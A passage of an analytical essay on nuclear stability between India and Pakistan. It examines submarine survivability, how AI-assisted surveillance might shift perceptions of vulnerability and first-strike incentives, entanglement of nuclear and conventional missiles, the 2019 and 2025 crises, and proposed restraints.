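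Stefanick also calculates how long it would take ten American attack submarines (which hunt other vessels) to find five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Stefanick assumes that each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms. The hunters also know which part of the sea each target is in, and nobody interferes with them. Even so, they would need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given missile submarine and a 77 per cent chance of finding all five.

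Both forecasts could be right, because Stefanick's covers 20 years that end before the 2050s begin. That would be a problem for India, whose next class of submarines is due in the mid-2030s and would still be in service in the 2050s.

### Searching the Bay of Bengal and the Arabian Sea

Stefanick studied American, Russian and Chinese submarines, but the same method gives a rough idea of how easily India's could be found. If a hunter sweeps a strip of width w at speed v for time t, and the target moves randomly within an area A, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−wvt/A). The table shows that chance for one hunter moving at 10 kilometres an hour for four days, the length of the fighting in May 2025.

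| Where the Indian boat could be | Hunter detects it at 10 km | Hunter detects it at 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| Northern bay only (200,000 sq km) | 9% | 17% |
| Whole bay (2 million sq km) | 1% | 2% |

Doubling the detection range would roughly double the hunter's chances, whether because the boat was noisier or because an AI system could detect a quiet boat from farther away. Longer-range missiles make a bigger difference, because they let the boat use ten times as much sea. These figures understate how long a real search would take, since the hunter would also have to deal with false alarms and Indian patrols.

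Pakistan is badly placed to make such a search. Its submarines would have to sail around the southern tip of India to reach the Bay of Bengal, and Fornasiero counts only eight in its fleet. Pakistan's best chance would come if an Indian submarine armed with K-15s entered the Arabian Sea.

China is the greater danger to India's missile submarines. It has more than 60 submarines, including at least six nuclear-powered attack submarines, though many would have to stay in the Pacific to face the United States. Singh warns that China could also search from ports in Myanmar or Bangladesh, using ships that tow sonar or uncrewed underwater vehicles. Both countries border the northern Bay of Bengal, where an Indian submarine would have to be to threaten Beijing with K-4 missiles.

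India has 17 conventional submarines, most of them ageing, and will have no nuclear-powered attack submarines until a leased Russian one arrives, which Peri expects by 2028. It could not realistically hunt Chinese missile submarines near China's coast. It can search its own waters much better, and The Week's *PM Modi commissions 3 Navy warships* (2026) reported that in June 2026 it commissioned another vessel for hunting submarines in shallow water, INS Agray. Geography also helps India against Pakistan, because a Pakistani submarine would have to be within 450 kilometres of Mumbai to fire a Babur-3 at the city. That area covers roughly 300,000 square kilometres of sea close to Indian airfields.

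All of these searches assume that the hunter has no idea where to start. A hunter that waits outside a port and follows a submarine as it leaves does not need to search. Stefanick quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the US Navy did this so well in the Cold War that it knew which Soviet missile submarines were at sea and had a boat following each one.

To follow a submarine, a pursuer must be quieter and at least as fast. The United States had that advantage over the Soviet Union, and China may have it over India, which developed Arihant as a technology demonstrator. No public measurements show how noisy India's submarines are. India can defend against a pursuer by searching behind a departing submarine with ships or aircraft, or by having the submarine lead the pursuer over seabed sensors.

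Noise and departures from port therefore matter more than AI for now. AI's most practical use may be watching the ports. The programs that flag changes at missile garrisons could also detect which berth at a naval base is empty, and Singh notes that India's boats differ enough in size for an observer to identify which one has left. An attacker would then learn when no missile submarine was at sea, though not where a departed boat had gone. India has only three missile submarines, so it cannot rule out days when none is at sea.

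## Would fear of losing nuclear weapons lead to their early use?

India is unlikely to find every Pakistani launcher, and Pakistan is even less likely to find every Indian one. But in a crisis, leaders would act on what they believed those odds to be. If Pakistan's leaders thought India was about to destroy their nuclear weapons, they might fire them early under what strategists call use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

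### Indian hints and Pakistani fears

Clary and Narang trace the pressure to Indian officials who have hinted at striking first. One is Shivshankar Menon, who was national security adviser until 2014 and led India's work on nuclear strategy. "Circumstances are conceivable in which India might find it useful to strike first," Menon wrote in 2016, referring to a case in which an opponent had declared it would certainly use nuclear weapons and India was certain that a launch was imminent. Menon still thought declaring no first use served India's interests. But he also wrote that if Pakistan used a short-range nuclear weapon, even against Indian troops inside Pakistan, India would be free to carry out a "comprehensive first strike".

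In 2019, B.S. Nagal, a retired general who once commanded India's nuclear forces, argued that India could adopt first use against an unpredictable opponent if its surveillance could track that opponent's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night and in all weather. AI-assisted radar satellites and drones would provide such tracking if they worked well enough.

India has not changed its official policy, and most of these men wrote after leaving office. Clary and Narang consider whether the hints are a bluff, or whether India's scientists are building accurate missiles without much political direction. They think it is more likely that India is deliberately seeking counterforce options. Pakistan cannot be sure which is true, so it has to prepare for a disarming strike regardless.

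In their account, Pakistan's fear of being disarmed gives it a reason to fire its whole arsenal first. India knows this, so it has a reason to strike before Pakistan does, which makes Pakistan's fear more reasonable. Former Indian officers told them that some of India's weapons are ready to launch within minutes or even seconds, so Pakistan might see no preparations before an attack.

Sahar Khan argues in her APLN commentary that AI only has to change perceptions of survivability, and such a change would come at the start of this chain. Leaders who believe that an enemy's AI can track their missile units, air bases and command centres may feel pressure to act first, even if the system works badly. India could not easily reassure Pakistani leaders, since it would have to reveal what its sensors can and cannot detect. Khan also warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output,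 could make an attacker overconfident.

Khan cites no case in which this has happened, but some strategists already hold the belief she fears. Raja Menon, a retired Indian admiral, wrote in *India's nuclear doctrine was built for 2003* (ThePrint, 2026) that mobility is "now shadowed in real time" and that vulnerable forces create acute pressure to act early. The satellite-tracking studies described earlier do not support such a strong claim about mobile launchers.

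### A simple model of striking first

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared the losses from striking first with the losses from waiting and risking an attack, for American and Soviet forces. A simple version of that comparison shows when fear alone could justify a first strike. Suppose a state loses L1 if it strikes first, L2 if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If the state thinks the chance of an attack is p, its expected loss from waiting is p × L2, so striking first has the smaller expected loss when p is greater than L1/L2.

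If nuclear war would be ruinous either way, the loss from striking first (L1) might be 95 and the loss from being struck first (L2) might be 100. The state should then wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If a first strike would destroy most of the opponent's weapons, L1 might fall to 40, and the state would gain by striking once it thought an attack more than 40 per cent likely.

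Fear on one side can also increase fear on the other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational opponents could become trapped in a cycle of rising fear. Suppose each government starts with a 20 per cent fear of attack and adds 6 percentage points for every 10 points of fear it sees in the other. Their estimates would rise to 32 per cent, then 39, then 44, and level off at 50. A government prepared to strike once its estimate reached 40 per cent would therefore do so, though neither side had wanted a war.

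The low threshold applies only to a state that can disarm its opponent, which India might hope to do. India's true L1 is probably much closer to 95, because a few surviving missiles could destroy Indian cities. The danger is that Indian leaders might trust a surveillance system that appeared to have located nearly every Pakistani launcher, and act as though L1 were 40.

Pakistan has no such hope, because it cannot disarm India. An Indian strike on Pakistan's nuclear forces would still be a catastrophe. Clary and Narang cite an estimate that one weapon large enough to destroy aircraft spread around the edge of Mushaf air base would kill nearly 400,000 people. But if Pakistan fired first, India could retaliate against cities and kill millions. L1 could then be greater than L2, so Pakistan would lose more by firing first than by waiting, even if it were certain that an attack was coming.

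If Pakistan waited, it might lose nearly its whole arsenal to an Indian first strike, but firing that arsenal first would not protect its cities. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university teaching notes, defines a state's "penalty for waiting" as the extra damage it would suffer if its enemy struck first instead of second. Pakistan's penalty would be small, because India could do almost as much damage after a Pakistani first strike as before one. Use-it-or-lose-it reasoning can obscure this by treating the loss of weapons as if it were the loss of the country.

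Pakistan therefore needs another reason to go first, such as a belief that early use would stop the war. Suppose firing one short-range missile at Indian troops would end the fighting with a loss of 20 if it worked, and bring full retaliation with a loss of 100 if it failed. If Pakistan's leaders thought the strike had a 70 per cent chance of working, L1 would be 44 (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100). At a 20 per cent chance, it would be 84. Shivshankar Menon's threat of a comprehensive first strike should make Pakistan less confident that limited use would work. But if Pakistan used a battlefield weapon anyway, the same threat would give it a reason to fire its long-range missiles at once.

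### Pakistan's other options

Pakistan can also respond to this fear without firing, most quickly by driving its launchers out of their garrisons, but India might think it was preparing to attack. In 2012 an Indian task force of retired officials, including a former commander of the nuclear forces, argued that a country "initiates" nuclear use when it assembles its weapons and deploys them with the intent of using them. Under that definition, India could interpret a move meant to protect the weapons as the start of nuclear use and strike first. Clary and Narang add that moving the weapons frequently would expose them to theft by militants.

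Pakistan could also let field commanders launch if they lost contact with the capital. This would make an attack on its leaders less useful, but one frightened or mistaken officer could then start a nuclear war. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Feroz Hassan Khan (2019) writes that Pakistan's command system must cope with sudden shifts from peace to crisis to war, which could make delegation tempting.

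Public descriptions suggest that Pakistan controls its nuclear weapons centrally, at least in peacetime. The National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, decides on nuclear use, and the military's Strategic Plans Division controls the weapons' movement. In July 2026 Pakistan appointed the first head of its new National Strategic Command, which Astro Awani's *Pakistan namakan panglima Markas Strategik Nasional baharu* (2026) describes as overseeing the country's nuclear weapons. According to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026), the commander is an army general whom the prime minister appoints on the army leadership's recommendation.

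Launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles, is probably the most dangerous option. It would save weapons that were about to be hit, but leaders would have only minutes to rule out a false alarm. Pakistan would also have to keep its warheads on its missiles instead of storing them in parts.

Building more warheads does not pressure anyone to decide quickly, though it costs money and gives Pakistan more weapons to guard. In 2019, Clary and Narang reported that Pakistan might have as many as 250 warheads by 2025, and warned of an arms race. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Pakistan had about 170 in 2025, the same as in 2023. Either Pakistan is less afraid of a disarming strike than Clary and Narang expected, or it is relying on other protections.

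### Missiles that could be nuclear or conventional

A country could also lose nuclear weapons in a war that its enemy meant to keep conventional. This is a danger of entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces so that an attack on one may also hit the other or look like an attack on it.

In March 2022 India fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile it had developed with Russia, into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. A Russian defence official has said that BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, but according to Clary and Narang, India's nuclear command had not officially given it a nuclear role by 2019. India called the launch an accident two days later. If Pakistan had had a policy of launch on warning, it might have had to decide on a response before India explained anything.

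India used BrahMos missiles in combat in May 2025, including against Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi. Pakistan's army and Strategic Plans Division have their headquarters in the city, so an attack there could look like the start of an attack on nuclear command. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile was nuclear (NDTV, *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*, 2025; The Week, 2025).

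A BrahMos flies about 30 to 45 kilometres in that time, roughly the distance at which a ground radar can first detect a low-flying missile, so Sanaullah's figure is plausible. But he is a politician who was arguing that Donald Trump had saved the world from disaster, and his remark does not show that anyone prepared a nuclear launch. Pakistan could also have waited for the missile to land, because one missile could not destroy its arsenal. It needed to decide within seconds only if it planned to launch on warning or feared losing its leaders.

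Pakistan's ground-launched Babur cruise missile has both conventional and nuclear roles, and India cannot tell which launchers are nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues identified Babur launchers in satellite images of the Akro garrison, which has an unusual underground facility where Pakistan probably stores the missiles. If Pakistan fired conventional Baburs at Indian air bases, India would have good reason to hunt the launchers and could unintentionally destroy nuclear ones.

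Pakistan built the Nasr missile to stop invading Indian troops, and its range is only about 70 kilometres. Kristensen and colleagues saw what look like Nasr launchers at Gujranwala, about 60 kilometres from the border. To be useful in a war, a launcher has to move close to the front, where Indian drones would already be looking for conventional rocket launchers. Nasr cannot reach India's major cities, so destroying a launcher would do little to disarm Pakistan. But Pakistan would have lost a nuclear weapon and might think India had begun to hunt for the rest.

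### Does the new rocket force help?

Pakistan announced its Army Rocket Force Command in August 2025, three months after the fighting with India. The force is for conventional missiles, including the Fatah-1 (range 140 km), the Fatah-2 (400 km) and the Fatah-4 cruise missile (700 km). Nuclear missiles remain under the Strategic Plans Division, according to Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan's Army Rocket Force* (2025).

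An article in South Asian Voices explains how Pakistan's new conventional missile force could reduce the danger. Pakistan used to rely on nuclear-capable missiles to strike deep inside India, and needed the National Command Authority's approval to use them, so even a conventional launch could look like a nuclear one. With the new force, Pakistan can answer a conventional attack in kind. A second South Asian Voices article (2025) accepts this but predicts that the next war will start with wider and more destructive missile strikes, because both sides will feel freer to use conventional weapons.

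The formal separation between the rocket force and Pakistan's nuclear forces would be less clear in satellite images. A Fatah-4 launcher may look much like a Babur launcher from above, and Pakistan could convert existing nuclear missiles for the rocket force. The South Asian Voices article names the Abdali as a missile the force might use, but Pakistan's military has said the Abdali can carry nuclear warheads. Quwa, a defence news site, notes that organisations under the Strategic Plans Division run Pakistan's missile production, so even a conventional missile might come from the same factories as a nuclear one.

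The force also creates a risk for India's arsenal. Another Quwa article suggests it could attack Indian missile launchers and command centres, some of which might have nuclear roles. In November 2026 the force gained a supersonic cruise missile, the Fatah-3, which Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan Army launches Fatah-3 Supersonic Cruise Missile* (2026) presents as part of conventional deterrence. Indian radar operators would have as much trouble telling whether it carries a nuclear warhead as Pakistani operators have with BrahMos. On balance, the rocket force does more to separate conventional from nuclear command than to help an enemy tell the two kinds of missile apart.

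### Finding launchers without identifying their warheads

Better surveillance can make these accidents more likely. Suppose Pakistan has 40 Babur launchers that look identical, ten of them carry nuclear warheads, and India is attacking the launchers to win a conventional missile battle. If India found and destroyed two at random, it would have a 44 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher. If AI helped it find and destroy 12, the chance would be more than 98 per cent, and on average three of the 12 would be nuclear.

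Better identification would help if India wanted to spare Pakistan's nuclear launchers. AI might identify them by their guard vehicles or by their visits to a warhead store. But India could use the same information to target them, so Pakistan has good reason to hide it. Giving conventional launchers distinctive trucks and bases would create a similar problem. India could more easily avoid hitting nuclear launchers, but it could also infer that any launcher without those features was probably nuclear. Better identification makes war safer only if Pakistan believes that India would use it to spare them.

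### What the crises of 2019 and 2025 show

The main argument against these fears is that India and Pakistan have fought twice in recent years without using nuclear weapons. In February 2019, Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot after a suicide attack. Pakistan shot down an Indian plane, captured its pilot and convened the National Command Authority. A senior Pakistani official warned India, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means", but Pakistan returned the pilot and the crisis ended.

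The fighting in 2025 went much further. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in April, India struck sites in Pakistan that it linked to militant groups. Pakistan answered with drones, rockets and missiles. India then hit air bases across Pakistan, including Nur Khan, Bholari near Karachi, and Sargodha. Kristensen and colleagues had previously assessed that the Sargodha base had a nuclear role. Local videos suggested an explosion at the Kirana Hills near Sargodha, where tunnels may hold nuclear weapons. India denied targeting the hills.

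Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May, though the defence minister later said it never took place. The two countries stopped fighting that day. Clary, in a 2025 study quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, judged that open nuclear signalling was lower than in many earlier crises.

India's strikes damaged nuclear-related bases, and Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the idea that such damage automatically leads to nuclear use, and against Clary and Narang's 2019 warning that every serious crisis now risked a nuclear exchange at the outset. But it is a weak test of what would happen if Pakistan thought India was trying to disarm it, because the strikes largely spared the nuclear arsenal and the Indian army did not invade. CLAWS's *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals A Doctrinal Shift* (2026), from an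 Indian army think tank, notes that Pakistan denied that the fighting had reached the threshold for using weapons like Nasr.

Two crises are also too few to rule out a serious risk of nuclear use. Even if the chance had been one in three in each crisis, there would have been a 44 per cent chance that neither led to it.

### Proposed restraints

In the APLN commentary, Khan proposes that both governments publicly promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. This would guard against a machine starting a war, but human leaders would still face use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Her proposal for a hotline to explain drone incidents would help more, especially if it also covered missiles. In March 2022, India could have called promptly to tell Pakistan that the BrahMos launch was an accident. During a war, Pakistan would have less reason to believe such a call.

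Khan also wants air-defence crews to confirm ambiguous alerts before attacking more targets, and wants both countries to avoid cyberattacks on systems close to nuclear command. Protecting communications would make leaders less afraid of losing control of their weapons, and so less likely to delegate launch authority. But neither side could easily check that the other was keeping a promise to avoid these cyberattacks, because cyber spying can look like preparation for an attack.

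India and Pakistan have a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites each January. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material. It offers little protection to mobile launchers, which have no fixed location to list. Listing a secret warhead store would also reveal its location, which the other side could use to attack it if the agreement failed.

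The South Asian Voices article on separating the forces suggests a further agreement not to attack certain sensitive military bases. This would address the danger more directly, since it could cover missile garrisons. Air bases would be harder to include, because India would give up the chance to hit conventional fighters that were attacking it. The article also proposes that both countries disclose which missiles carry which payloads. Pakistan could start by keeping the Abdali out of its rocket force, and India by stating that BrahMos has no nuclear role. Neither step would require revealing where any nuclear weapon is.
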